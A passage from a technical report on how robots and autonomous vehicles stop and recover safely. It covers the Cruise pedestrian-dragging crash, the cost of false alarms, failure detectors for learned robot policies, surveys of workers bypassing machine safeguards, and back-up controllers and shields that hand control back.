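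Of the 536 reports of system errors, 23 recorded an injury and one a death, or 4.5% in total. This low share is consistent with a halt doing limited harm when help is already in the room, but the evidence is weak because the reports often lack detail and do not establish how long patients waited or whether the halt caused the injury. Manufacturers and distributors submitted about 98% of the reports, and many incidents go unreported, so the counts are minimums. For comparison, the United States had more than 1.74 million robotic procedures between 2007 and 2013 alone, and the vast majority went without problems.

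The urgency depends on the operation. A halt during heart surgery leaves less time to decide, so it matters more that the team has practised removing the instruments. In heart, chest, head and neck surgery, teams changed to another technique about 90 times per 100,000 procedures, three times as often as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Alemzadeh and colleagues attribute such differences to more complex operations and less experience with robots. They recommend better training for technical problems, and monitors that warn the team of a coming fault and guide it through the remedy.

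### The car that moved too soon

All these cases support letting a robot move. The best-known counterexample is a crash in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023, when a car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath.

The main public account is a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote it for its clients, Cruise and General Motors, and did not evaluate the safety of the cars. An appendix by the engineering consultancy Exponent covers the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both documents and draws the safety lessons they left out.

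The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had set off side by side at a green light. A woman was crossing the road ahead of them against the signal, and oncoming traffic made her stop in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The events that followed took less than ten seconds.

| Time after the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
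|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car hits the woman at about 30 kilometres per hour, and its software classifies the crash as a side impact |
| 0.23 seconds | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts moving again in order to pull over |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote assistants connect and find it already pulling over |
| 5.8 seconds | It detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down |
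| 8.8 seconds | It stops for good |

The car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. Without the slipping wheel, it might have continued for up to 30 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

The manoeuvre was meant to increase safety by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, which, as Koopman notes, need not be the least risky option. The car had already stopped, but it moved again to reach a stop that its software rated as better. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a monitor that checked only for broken components would have had no fault to act on.

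### What the car would have needed to know

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found three errors. The car's software failed to detect where the woman was, and it was wrong about which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. A car should establish all three facts before it moves after a crash.

The most important question is whether anyone could be under the car or caught against it. The car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute before the impact, and one of its cameras had captured the Nissan hitting her, but it then lost track of her. The car's own body blocked its laser sensors' view of the area around the front bumper, so detecting nothing there was weak evidence that no one was there. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected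 them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person.

A latched stop at a light curtain deals with the same problem by treating the robot cell as occupied until a person has checked it. A car could likewise assume that a pedestrian who vanishes at the moment of a collision is underneath. Small robots have this blind spot too. Masson mentions a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping centre that drove into a toddler in 2016 because it could not detect him after he had fallen over.

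Whether to move also depends on the kind of crash. Pulling over may be sensible after a light knock on the side, but Exponent's report concedes that after a frontal impact with a pedestrian, an attentive driver would not have driven on without investigating.

The car also had to determine whether moving was worthwhile. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, on a street with a 40 km/h speed limit, so the harm per minute from staying there was probably small. An error in the car's estimate of its position could make a pointless move look useful, and Koopman reports that a mapping error contributed to the decision to set off.

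Finally, the car would have needed to know how soon help could come. It stood still for a twentieth of a second, while the remote assistants needed up to five seconds to connect. According to interview notes in the Quinn Emanuel report, one of them saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and could see and hear the bumps. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved without an override from these assistants. Even at the risk in the invented fast-lane example, waiting 30 seconds adds only 0.0005 units of harm. That is a tenth of the harm from moving in that example, and the chance that moving injures someone who may be under the wheels is far higher than 1 in 200.

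The check that EU rules require after an accident might not have kept the car still. It assesses the car's condition, so a car with working brakes and sensors could presumably pass even with a person underneath.

The woman would still have been in danger if the car had stayed still. When it stopped, one of its tyres was resting on her leg, and firefighters found her pinned beneath it. A robot arm that has trapped someone can usually back out the way it came, but a car that reverses off a person may run over them a second time. She needed people who could see how she was lying and lift the car.

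## Downtime, false alarms and bypassed safeguards

Most stops are less dangerous than a halt under an ice shelf or in a fast lane, and only interrupt work. These interruptions can still lead to a safety problem, because people who have to restart a robot several times a day look for ways to save time, and the check before a restart is easy to skip.

### Availability

Engineers express the lost time as availability, the share of time in which a machine can work:

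*A* = *T* / (*T* + *R*)

Availability is *T*/(*T* + *R*), where *T* is the mean running time between stops and *R* is the mean time from a stop until the robot works again. Suppose a robot stops once every eight hours (480 minutes) of running. If the stop is a hold that ends by itself after one minute, availability is 480/481, or 99.8%. If the robot waits 20 minutes for a person, availability is 480/500, or 96%.

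The difference matters more in a fleet. In a warehouse with 50 such robots, 96% availability means that two are stopped at any moment, on average. If each restart takes up someone's time for the full 20 minutes, restarts occupy the equivalent of two people full-time. With the one-minute hold, usually no robots are stopped, and nobody has to go to a robot to restart it.

Availability depends only on the ratio of recovery time, *R*, to running time between stops, *T*, so long waits are acceptable if stops are rare. Spacecraft take an average of 56 hours to recover from safe mode, which is acceptable because months pass between events. The warehouse robot would have to run for 160 hours between stops to reach 99.8% availability with 20-minute waits.

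### Why most stops may be false

A false stop is one that the monitor triggers when there is no danger. Suppose a robot meets one hazard per 1,000 hours of running, and its monitor catches every hazard but also triggers a false stop every 10 hours. In 1,000 hours, the robot makes 100 false stops and one necessary one, so about 99% of its stops are false.

A monitor can be very accurate and still produce this result. One that checks its sensors ten times a second and stops the robot by mistake once in ten hours is wrong in only one of 360,000 checks. For half of its stops to be necessary, it could make only one such error in 36 million checks. Improving the robot's main controller increases the proportion of false stops, because the robot gets into real danger less often. If that happens only once in 2,000 hours, the same monitor produces 200 false stops for every necessary one.

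An error rate per check can mislead because each run includes many checks. *CheckVLA* (2026), which describes a system that checks a robot's actions as it works, instead counts the runs with at least one unnecessary intervention. If a monitor had a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 100 independent checks, it would interrupt 63% of the runs that would have succeeded. Successive readings usually resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above 1%.

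Nearly all the lost time then comes from false stops. At 20 minutes per restart, the 100 false stops cause 33 hours of downtime, compared with 20 minutes for the necessary one.

### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

False alarms are a particular problem for robots that run on learned policies, which are control software that engineers train on examples instead of writing by hand. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports success rates of 80 to 90% for these models on familiar tasks but only 30 to 60% on new ones. Several groups have therefore built detectors that predict failures during a run, so that the robot can stop or a person can take over. These are usually task failures, such as a dropped block, and not injuries, so the detectors are not strictly safety monitors, but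 their alarms can stop a robot in the same way.

The detector in *SAFE* reads the policy's activations, the numbers that the model computes on the way from image to movement. Failing runs produce similar activations even when the tasks differ. At every step, the detector turns the activations into a failure score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a limit. A method called conformal prediction sets this limit from the scores of successful runs and a maximum false-alarm rate, α, chosen by the designer. With α = 0.05, at most 5% of new successful runs should trigger an alarm at any point in the run. In simulated tasks that the detector had not trained on, a failed run scored higher than a successful one in about 78% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The tests on a real arm covered 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each.

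The 5% guarantee assumes that the robot's work resembles the runs that set the limit. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFECAST* that the limit becomes unreliable when there is more clutter, the lighting changes or someone words the instruction differently. They added runs with altered scenes and instructions to the detector's training and calibration, then tested it on a real arm with two policies. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right, rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with the first policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 with the second. However, a detector that flagged every run would have scored 0.73 with the first and 0.77 with the second.

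In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) built a failure detector that needs only successful runs, because collecting failed ones can be dangerous. It raises an alarm when both the camera images look unfamiliar and the policy's next action is uncertain. They tested it on five tasks, including two on real robots, which had to fold a rope into a pretzel shape and push a chair into place.

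*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that also gives a reason for its alarm. It separates the policy's activations into features that people can name, such as "gripper about to close". If that feature is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the policy is probably about to close the gripper too early.

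| Detector and test | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, five tasks, sensitive limit | 91% | 35% |
| Römer and colleagues, five tasks, stricter limit | 72% | 16% |
| Ahmed and colleagues, four simulated tasks | 99% | 3% |
| Ahmed and colleagues, real robot placing a pot and lid on a stove | 8 of 11 | 13% (one run) |

Römer and colleagues averaged their results over limits meant to keep false alarms between 1 and 10%, so even the stricter version exceeded its target. A likely reason is that they changed the objects and starting positions in the tests, and the guarantee does not cover unfamiliar conditions.

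Ahmed and colleagues' real robot also had to stack cups. The detector caught every attempt that failed on the second cup and none that failed on the first. The difference between simulation and reality may be smaller than these results suggest, because there were few real attempts and the operator ended each failing one about two seconds after it went wrong, so the detector had little to learn from. So far, the 3% comes only from simulation.

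### When an alarm is worth acting on

A detector can predict failures well and still make a robot slower. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured this in simulation, where they could repeatedly return a robot to the same moment and try different responses. They also calculated the loss from stopping the robot at every alarm and restarting the task, counting each scene reset as one unit and the time for a typical successful run as a tenth of a unit.

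Stopping pays off only if the share of successful runs that the detector flags is below

*f*\* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *S*/*C*

where *p* is the share of runs that fail, *S* is the average saving per failed run, and *C* is the cost of a false alarm. With one capable policy, 13.7% of runs failed. A simple monitor that raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress caught 88% of these failures, but often late, so *S* was only about 0.08. *C* was about 1.24, because a false alarm costs a reset and another attempt. This gives a break-even rate of 1.01%, but the monitor flagged 7.25% of successful runs.

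With the two capable policies, even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would lose more time than it saved if it flagged more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs. A detector modelled on the one in *SAFE*, with a limit tuned for 5% false alarms, flagged 26.5%. None of the real monitors did better than letting these policies run without interruption. With deliberately weakened policies, the *SAFE*-style detector saved time in three of six evaluations, and it saved the most time where 34% of runs failed.

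These results depend on failures doing no damage. Every failed run in the study ran out of time, so an alarm saved only the remaining minutes. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm came early enough to prevent it, the break-even false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 11%, and the monitor with 7.25% false alarms would be worth having. If a failure could kill someone, far more false stops would be acceptable, provided that people respond as carefully to the hundredth as to the first.

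An alarm also needs an effective response. *Body and Soul* (2026) cites work in which Soddy and colleagues predicted a policy's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably improved its success. Human intervention can work better. In an exploratory test in *RoboRecover* (2026), an operator who took control at the monitor's first alarm completed 88% of 50 simulated scenarios, but this requires an operator who is free at that moment.

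### Paying someone to close a door

If a passenger leaves a Waymo robotaxi's door ajar, the car cannot continue until someone shuts it (Euronews, 2026). Nothing is broken and the route may be clear, but the car cannot close the door itself, so it cannot undo the stop and Waymo may have to send a person.

In Atlanta, Waymo has tried paying nearby drivers for DoorDash, a food-delivery company, to close its cars' doors. One offer guaranteed $6.25, plus $5 once the driver had verified that the door was closed, according to Engadget's *DoorDashers are getting paid to close Waymo's self-driving car doors*. In California, Waymo uses a towing app called Honk. Jacobs, in *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20*, reports fees of about $22 to $24 for closing a door and $60 to $80 for a tow, which a car may need if its battery runs out.

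Besides incurring the fee, the car earns nothing while it waits, and it may be blocking a lane. One tow operator told the *Washington Post* that just finding the car could take ten minutes to an hour. Waymo does not give rescuers the exact location, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*. Search time can therefore make up almost all of *R* in the availability formula, and giving rescuers a more precise location would shorten *R* more than having a faster worker would.

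The fees also do not guarantee that someone will come. During the San Francisco power cut, the manager of one towing company declined jobs because they paid less than the $250 he normally charges to move an all-wheel-drive car. A company that budgets for rescues at the rate it pays on ordinary days may not be able to buy enough of them during an event like this.

Waymo's cars also play a message asking passers-by to shut the door. This costs the company nothing and can be much faster than sending a paid worker, but it relies on strangers to restart the car. The total cost is unknown because the accounts come from individual tow operators and a screenshot of one job offer. Waymo and DoorDash called a door left ajar a "rare event" in a joint statement to 404 Media, which reported on the scheme in *Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars*. Waymo is testing a new model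 with automatic doors, which would remove the cause of these stops.

### Resets without checking

A latched stop protects people only if someone checks the area before pressing the reset button. With the monitor from the earlier example, an operator finds nothing in about 100 checks for every one that reveals a hazard. At two minutes per check, those 100 checks take more than three hours. An operator who presses the button without looking gets the same result 99% of the time and returns to work sooner, and each uneventful reset makes the next check seem less necessary.

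A more sensitive monitor can therefore make a robot cell less safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one monitor stops the robot for 90% of hazards and rarely triggers a false stop, and that operators check properly after 95% of its stops. A second monitor catches 99% of hazards but triggers so many false stops that operators check properly after only 60%. If the hazard remains until someone finds it, as when a person is hidden behind a machine, the first monitor prevents harm in 86% of cases and the second in 59%. If the hazard has passed by the time of the reset, a careless reset does no harm, and the second monitor is better.

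It is hard to establish how often people reset a machine without checking, because a control system can record that someone pressed the button but not whether they looked first. Accident investigations offer some evidence, but only about cases that ended in an accident. At Ajin's plant, where sensor faults were frequent, workers regularly did not use the locks.

### Safeguards switched off

People can also disable the safeguard, for example by fitting a spare actuator into a gate switch so that the control system receives a closed-gate signal while the gate is open.

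A widely quoted estimate of how common bypassing is comes from *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a two-part survey for HVBG, the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers. In the first part, 940 people filled in a short questionnaire, and about 65% of them were safety inspectors or company safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that people had bypassed almost 37% of protective devices, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. The company specialists gave a lower figure, just under a third. In the second part, inspectors examined 202 actual cases in metalworking firms, together with the machine's operator where possible.

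Time was the most common motive. Faster work, time pressure or higher output accounted for 43% of the reasons given in the questionnaire, according to the full report published by DGUV, HVBG's successor. But *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports that some machines could not be used in certain operating modes without bypassing a safeguard. It also reports that operators rated the resulting danger much lower than the inspectors did.

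The 37% is an average of expert opinions, as nobody counted the devices. The 202 cases don't give a rate either, because inspectors filled in the second questionnaire only after they had found or been told about a bypass. These cases probably over-represent bypasses that are easy to see, compared with changes hidden in software.

A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected answers from 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. This does not show that the problem has shrunk since 2006, because the first survey covered protective devices in metalworking and the second covered machines in all industries. In wood and metal processing, the newer estimate was 39.6%. However, 57.3% of respondents thought bypassing had become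 less common over the previous decade.

Respondents to the newer survey most often named troubleshooting and clearing faults (63.3%) as occasions for bypassing safeguards, followed by set-up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). On these occasions, the machine has already stopped and someone needs to see why, as at Ajin.

Managers' attitudes also appear to matter. Respondents estimated that safeguards were bypassed on 33% of machines in companies where managers tolerated it at least sometimes, and on 22.9% elsewhere. An accident due to a bypassed safeguard had occurred in 36.8% of the tolerant companies and 17.9% of the others. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news report on the survey, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to bypassed safeguards.

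### Whether bypassing counts against latched stops

A latched stop protects nobody while it is bypassed, but many safety specialists attribute bypassing to machine design and management rather than to the latch itself. KAN, a German commission that represents safety interests in standard-setting, argues in *Machine safety* (2012) that people often defeat safeguards because machines, including many newer ones, offer no safe way to set them up or find faults. An article in Manufacturing AUTOMATION recommends finding out what workers and employers gain from a bypass before blaming anyone. On this view, makers should add a safe mode for troubleshooting, and managers should stop tolerating bypasses. The latch can stay, because a person the light curtain cannot detect is still in danger.

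The newer survey gives this reply some support. In it, 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as gates with a switch. Only 14.9% said the same of protective devices such as light curtains, which DGUV attributes to these devices hindering work less. Either type can trigger a latched stop, so the latch alone cannot explain the difference.

But the reply does not justify every latch. To the operator, a latch is part of the design, like the gate and the buttons. Where a sensor can confirm that nobody is in danger, a latch only gives people a reason to disable the device. The maker cannot put all the blame on operators. According to the 2006 report, the European machinery rules of the time already required makers to allow for the ways people could reasonably be expected to use a machine.

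The surveys show that designers should expect people to bypass safeguards, especially those that get in the way of clearing faults. They don't show whether latching causes more bypassing, because neither survey compared latched stops with stops that end automatically. The link between bypassing and managers' tolerance of it also doesn't show that tolerance causes bypassing, since managers may tolerate it because their machines are hard to run otherwise. Both surveys covered factory machinery, so it is uncertain how far their findings apply to robots on a pavement or an airfield.

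A company could use machine records to test whether false stops lead to hasty resets. If it takes 30 seconds to walk round a robot cell and someone presses reset three seconds after the stop, that person has not checked the cell. The company could count such resets, reduce false stops on some of its machines, and count again. If hasty resets became a smaller share of all resets on those machines but not on the others, false stops would be at least part of the cause. If the share did not change, the company would have more reason to look at its training and supervision.

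## Interventions that the robot can end by itself

If a robot can safely end a stop by itself, nobody has to fetch it, and people don't get into the habit of pressing reset without looking. Engineers can build such interventions in several ways, but each works only under certain conditions. A robot that resumes by itself can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices.

### Blocking only the dangerous movement

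One way to avoid stranding a robot is to block less of its movement. The runway robot needed this to do its job. It measures a lamp with a light sensor on an arm that sticks out on its right, and drives close enough for the sensor to pass above the lamp, so it has to work in a warning state.

Masson first tried a collision rule whose only intervention was a full stop. The two laser scanners on the robot's body could detect an obstacle but not its height, so the monitor had to treat a lamp like a pedestrian and stop the robot before it came near either. This was safe, but it would have prevented the robot from ever measuring a lamp.

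The solution began with a third scanner, mounted higher up on the arm. If a scanner on the body detects something and the one on the arm does not, the object is low enough to pass under the arm. The monitor could now recognise a lamp but could still respond only with a full stop. Masson therefore added an intervention that restricts right turns, because the lamps are on that side. The robot can drive on past the lamp or turn away from it, but cannot get any closer.

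In a simplified model with one obstacle, SMOF then found a safe and permissive strategy. The monitor applies a full stop when a high obstacle is close, and restricts right turns when the robot is moving and a low obstacle is beside it. The monitor therefore intervenes the whole time the robot is measuring lamps, but does not interrupt the work.

The strategy assumes that low obstacles stay where they are, because restricting the robot's turns does not help if the obstacle moves towards it. A small animal would break this assumption. The restriction also has to be as dependable as the full stop, and finding one that Sterela's engineers could build to that standard took several rounds of discussion. In the model, any high obstacle can move away, so the full stop is reversible. If the obstacle is a parked trolley, the robot will wait until someone moves it.

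A monitor can also slow the robot down. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a set of slides from Amazon Robotics, Negri (2026) proposes graduated responses for warehouse robots that can currently only drive normally or make an emergency stop. The speed limit would be 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person and 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. A robot braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second but only 12.5 centimetres from 0.5, so the monitor can let a slow robot come much closer to a person before stopping it. Robots would also slow to 0.5 metres per second if a sensor deteriorated or the software received unfamiliar input. Amazon is still developing the system and plans a 30-day pilot with ten robots.

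### Switching to a back-up controller and back

A back-up controller is a simple, trusted controller that takes over from the main one when danger is near. Engineers have used this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, in aircraft and robots for years, but most designs specified only when the back-up takes over. In *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) added rules for handing control back to the main controller. They tested the framework on a surveillance drone.

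The designer defines a set of safe states, φ_safe, and a smaller set inside it, φ_safer. A decision module checks the robot's state *s* once every period Δ and applies two rules:

- If the main controller is in charge and Reach(*s*, \*, 2Δ) ⊄ φ_safe, the back-up takes over.
- If the back-up is in charge and *s* is in φ_safer, the main controller takes over again.

Reach(*s*, \*, 2Δ) is the set of all states the robot could reach within two periods, whatever commands it received. The asterisk stands for any controller, so engineers do not have to analyse the main one.

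Three conditions make the switching work:

1. As long as the back-up is in charge, a robot that starts in φ_safe stays there.
2. From every state in φ_safe, the back-up brings the robot into φ_safer within a finite time and keeps it there for at least one period.
3. From every state in φ_safer, the robot stays in φ_safe for at least two periods under any controller.

Desai and colleagues point out that their safety proof does not need the second condition, so a back-up that strands the robot forever can still be proved safe. SMOF's permissiveness requires only that a path back to work exists. The second condition is stricter because the back-up must take the robot along that path.

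### A worked example at the prohibited zone

The runway robot drives at up to 1.4 metres per second when it measures lamps. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared and Δ is 0.1 seconds, it needs 1.4² ÷ 2 = 0.98 metres to stop. It can travel another 0.28 metres in two periods, so the back-up has to take over when the robot is less than 1.26 metres from the zone.

The rule allows for two periods because the robot may be just outside 1.26 metres at one check, so the decision module doesn't switch to the back-up until the next check, when the robot is at about 1.12 metres. The back-up may need up to one more period to issue its first command. By then the robot is at 0.98 metres, with exactly enough room to stop at the boundary. A real design would add a margin for errors in the measured distance.

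If the designer sets the distance for handing control back at 2 metres, whether the robot ever reaches that distance depends on what the back-up can do.

| | Back-up only brakes | Back-up brakes, then reverses at 0.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over | Below 1.26 m | Below 1.26 m |
| Robot halts | 0 to 0.28 m from the zone | 0 to 0.28 m from the zone |
| Robot reaches 2 m | Never | 10 to 11.5 seconds after braking starts |
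| Main controller gets control back | Never | Yes |

Both back-ups keep the robot out of the zone, but the one that only brakes fails the second condition. In Masson's model, driving backwards would add the missing path from "close" to "far" and make the intervention reversible.

The gap between 1.26 and 2 metres prevents rapid switching. If the back-up returned control at 1.26 metres, the main controller could lose it again at the next check. From 2 metres, even a robot that heads straight back at full speed has about half a second before the back-up takes over. A wider gap would reduce switching further, but it would keep the slow back-up in control for longer.

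Sterela's safety rules forbid its robot from reversing, so the robot would need sensors that cover the area behind it before it could back up in this way. It would also need an accurate estimate of its position. SOTER assumes that the estimate of the robot's state is accurate within known bounds. If that estimate is wrong, a robot that reverses away from the boundary on its map could drive into the real zone.

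### How well control returns in practice

In SOTER's tests, a drone flew between fixed points among obstacles. Its main controller, which came from an open-source autopilot and was tuned for speed, took 10 seconds on average when used alone but could hit something. The back-up alone took 24 seconds, and switching between the two with SOTER took 14 seconds.

Desai and colleagues also simulated 104 hours of flight over about 1,500 kilometres. On 109 occasions, the back-up controller took control and avoided a possible failure. The main controller flew the drone more than 96% of the time. If each takeover had been a latched stop, someone would have had to restart the drone about once an hour.

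The drone also crashed 34 times. Each time, the decision module had switched to the back-up, but the computer did not run the back-up's program in time. If the 109 cases do not include these crashes, the drone crashed in nearly a quarter of the dangerous situations. The safety proof assumes that every program runs on schedule, which the ordinary operating system in the simulation did not ensure. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes.

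The drone had a separate decision module for its battery. When the charge might soon be too low for a safe landing, the back-up controller landed the drone, and the main controller regained control only once the charge was above 85%. Unless the drone lands on a charger, someone has to plug it in, so the drone cannot undo the stop by itself even though there is a rule for ending it.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent design with several back-ups. It was tested on a wheeled robot meant for parcel deliveries, which had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. One back-up drove more slowly than the other but could recover from more positions. Before the robot set off, a program calculated the positions and headings from which each back-up was certain to bring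 it back, separately for gentle and sharp bends.

While the robot drives, the decision module predicts where the main controller's next command will take it. If no back-up could recover the robot from there, a back-up takes over immediately. The slower back-up can start the recovery and pass control to the faster one along the way. The main controller gets control back only when the robot is well inside a region around the path where recovery is certain.

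In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, Jäger and colleagues made the main controller steer the wrong way for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path in 4,000 runs, although the decision module looked ahead only one step of 0.05 seconds. On the physical robot, the module had to look much further ahead. The table gives the total results for all the back-ups and bends they tested on circular tracks.

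| Look-ahead | Interventions | Times the robot went beyond 1 m | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Jäger and colleagues compensated by lengthening the look-ahead until the violations stopped, so the evidence for the physical robot comes from these tests, not from the proof. All three violations with the half-second look-ahead occurred when both back-ups were available. In the one they examined most closely, control had passed directly to the faster back-up.

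A neural network trained on recordings of a human driver steered the robot round an urban test track. In three runs with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the network lost control about once per run, for about a second at most, and regained control each time without human help.

### Trying a gentler response first

A monitor can try a mild response and keep the hard stop in reserve. Kane and Koopman (2013), in *Ride-through for Autonomous Vehicles*, reduced shutdowns by tolerating small, brief violations of a safety rule. In an invented example, a vehicle should not exceed 5 metres per second, but its controller often overshoots to 5.4 for less than a second. A monitor with a single fixed limit needs that limit to be about 5.5 to avoid false stops, so it misses a fault that holds the vehicle at 5.3. A monitor that stops the vehicle after one second above 5, or immediately above 5.5, catches that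 fault without stopping for the overshoot.

Kane and Koopman's method detected speeding better on an autonomous utility vehicle and shortened the stopping distance in a shutdown, without causing more false alarms. It suits rules with a built-in margin, where a brief violation does no harm, but would not suit a rule against touching people.

Masson reports that Kane and Koopman also describe a soft stop, in which the main controller tries to bring the vehicle into a safe state. If that fails, a reliable hard stop follows. The soft stop may not work if the fault is in the controller itself, so the monitor has to trigger it early enough to leave time for the hard stop. If the runway robot's controller had one second to respond and did nothing, the robot would travel another 1.4 metres, so the soft stop would have to begin 2.66 metres from the zone instead of 1.26. This may be worthwhile on an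 open airfield, but in a narrow aisle the robot would trigger soft stops repeatedly.

Shields are monitors that correct a controller's outputs one at a time. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) explain them with traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. If the controller turns both lights green, the shield immediately changes at least one to red. It alters as few outputs as it can and does not halt the controller.

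After a violation, the shield may deviate from the controller's outputs for at most *k* steps in a row, and then has to let them through again. If a second violation happens during this recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the rules but no longer minimizes its interference. For example, the lights could stay red for longer than necessary.

A shield cannot always guarantee recovery within a fixed number of steps, because the guarantee must hold even if the controller behaves in the worst possible way. Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, found no shield with this guarantee for software that planned drone missions. They therefore designed shields that hand back control as soon as the controller's behaviour allows it and that can handle new errors during recovery. However, a controller that keeps making errors may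 never get control back.

### Returning control to a pilot

The system that rescued an unconscious F-16 pilot over Arizona in 2016 returns control automatically. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and begins a recovery at the last moment when one is still possible. Once the path ahead is clear, it gives the controls back without approval from anyone on the ground. The US Air Force has used the system on F-16s since 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

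Returning control to the pilot automatically works well here because the terrain does not move and one manoeuvre nearly always removes the danger. The pilot is also usually fit to fly again within seconds. If the pilot stayed unconscious, the aircraft could descend again, and the system would have to repeat the recovery. The system cannot land the aircraft, so a person eventually has to take over.

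### Continuing without waiting for Earth

Spacecraft normally wait in safe mode for instructions, but some manoeuvres cannot be delayed. NASA's Cassini probe had one chance to enter orbit around Saturn, in the summer of 2004. It had to fire its engine for about an hour and a half, and a radio signal took almost as long to reach Earth. If the probe had stopped the burn and waited for instructions, it would have flown past the planet before they arrived.

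Engineers therefore programmed Cassini to deal with a fault and carry on, using its spare engine if necessary. The computer ended the burn when the accelerometers showed that the probe had slowed down enough, so it could have made up for an interruption by burning longer. The burn went as planned.

A spacecraft can resume by itself in this way only if its computer can measure how much of the task is left and it has spare parts that it can switch to without help. Even then, continuing with an unexplained fault is risky. The risk made sense for Cassini because stopping would have ended the mission. BepiColombo's interrupted burn in November 2026 left it in an orbit that its controllers could work with, so waiting for them did much less harm than it would have done to Cassini.

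### A gradual handover to a remote operator

If a robot cannot end a stop by itself, a remote operator may be able to give it just enough freedom to continue. In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) developed a system that allows this for a driverless delivery van. An on-board monitor, which they call a dependability cage, calculates a safe zone around the van from its speed and steering. If the laser scanners detect an obstacle in the zone, or the camera image becomes too blurred, the monitor triggers an emergency stop and alerts the operator.

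The operator looks at live images from the van and chooses what happens next.

| Cause of the stop | Operator's response |
|---|---|
| A rubbish bin narrows the road | Switches the van to limited autonomy, with a smaller safe zone, and watches as it drives past |
| A person is playing with a ball on the road | Waits until the road is clear, then restores full autonomy |
| Leaves cover the camera | Asks someone nearby to remove them, checks the image, then restores full autonomy |

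The operator can also drive the van remotely. In limited autonomy, the van drives itself, but the operator shares responsibility for safety and can stop it at any time. After passing the bin, the van requests full autonomy, and the operator has to confirm that the problem is over.

This stop is still irreversible because only a person can end it, but they can usually do so from a desk. However, a smaller safe zone gives less protection, so the operator has to judge from camera images whether the van will fit through the gap.

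Aniculaesei and colleagues tested these situations with a one-eighth-scale model car and repeated some of them with a full-size vehicle on a test track. The handovers worked in these tests, but the paper gives no waiting times or failure rates. It reports that the full-size vehicle, driving at 5 to 20 metres per second, requested the emergency stop 1 metre before impact. Even at the lowest speed, stopping in 1 metre would take a deceleration of 12.5 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can provide, so the figure may instead refer to where the vehicle came to rest. The formal check of the switching rules assumes that communication delays between the van and the operator are negligible, which may not be true on a busy mobile network.

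In future, Aniculaesei and colleagues want the van to request limited autonomy before it reaches the obstacle, so that it can steer round the obstacle without stopping. The van would presumably still have to stop if the operator did not answer in time.

### How automatic return can go wrong

Suppose the runway robot has the reversing back-up and the wrong map, and its route leads through the prohibited zone. It drives to the boundary, the back-up reverses it to 2 metres away and returns control, and it drives to the boundary again. Each cycle takes about 11 seconds, so the back-up takes over more than 300 times an hour until the battery is flat. The robot never enters the zone, and a path to every state it needs always exists, so SMOF's checks would not detect a problem. A full stop would have brought out an operator, who might have found the wrong map.

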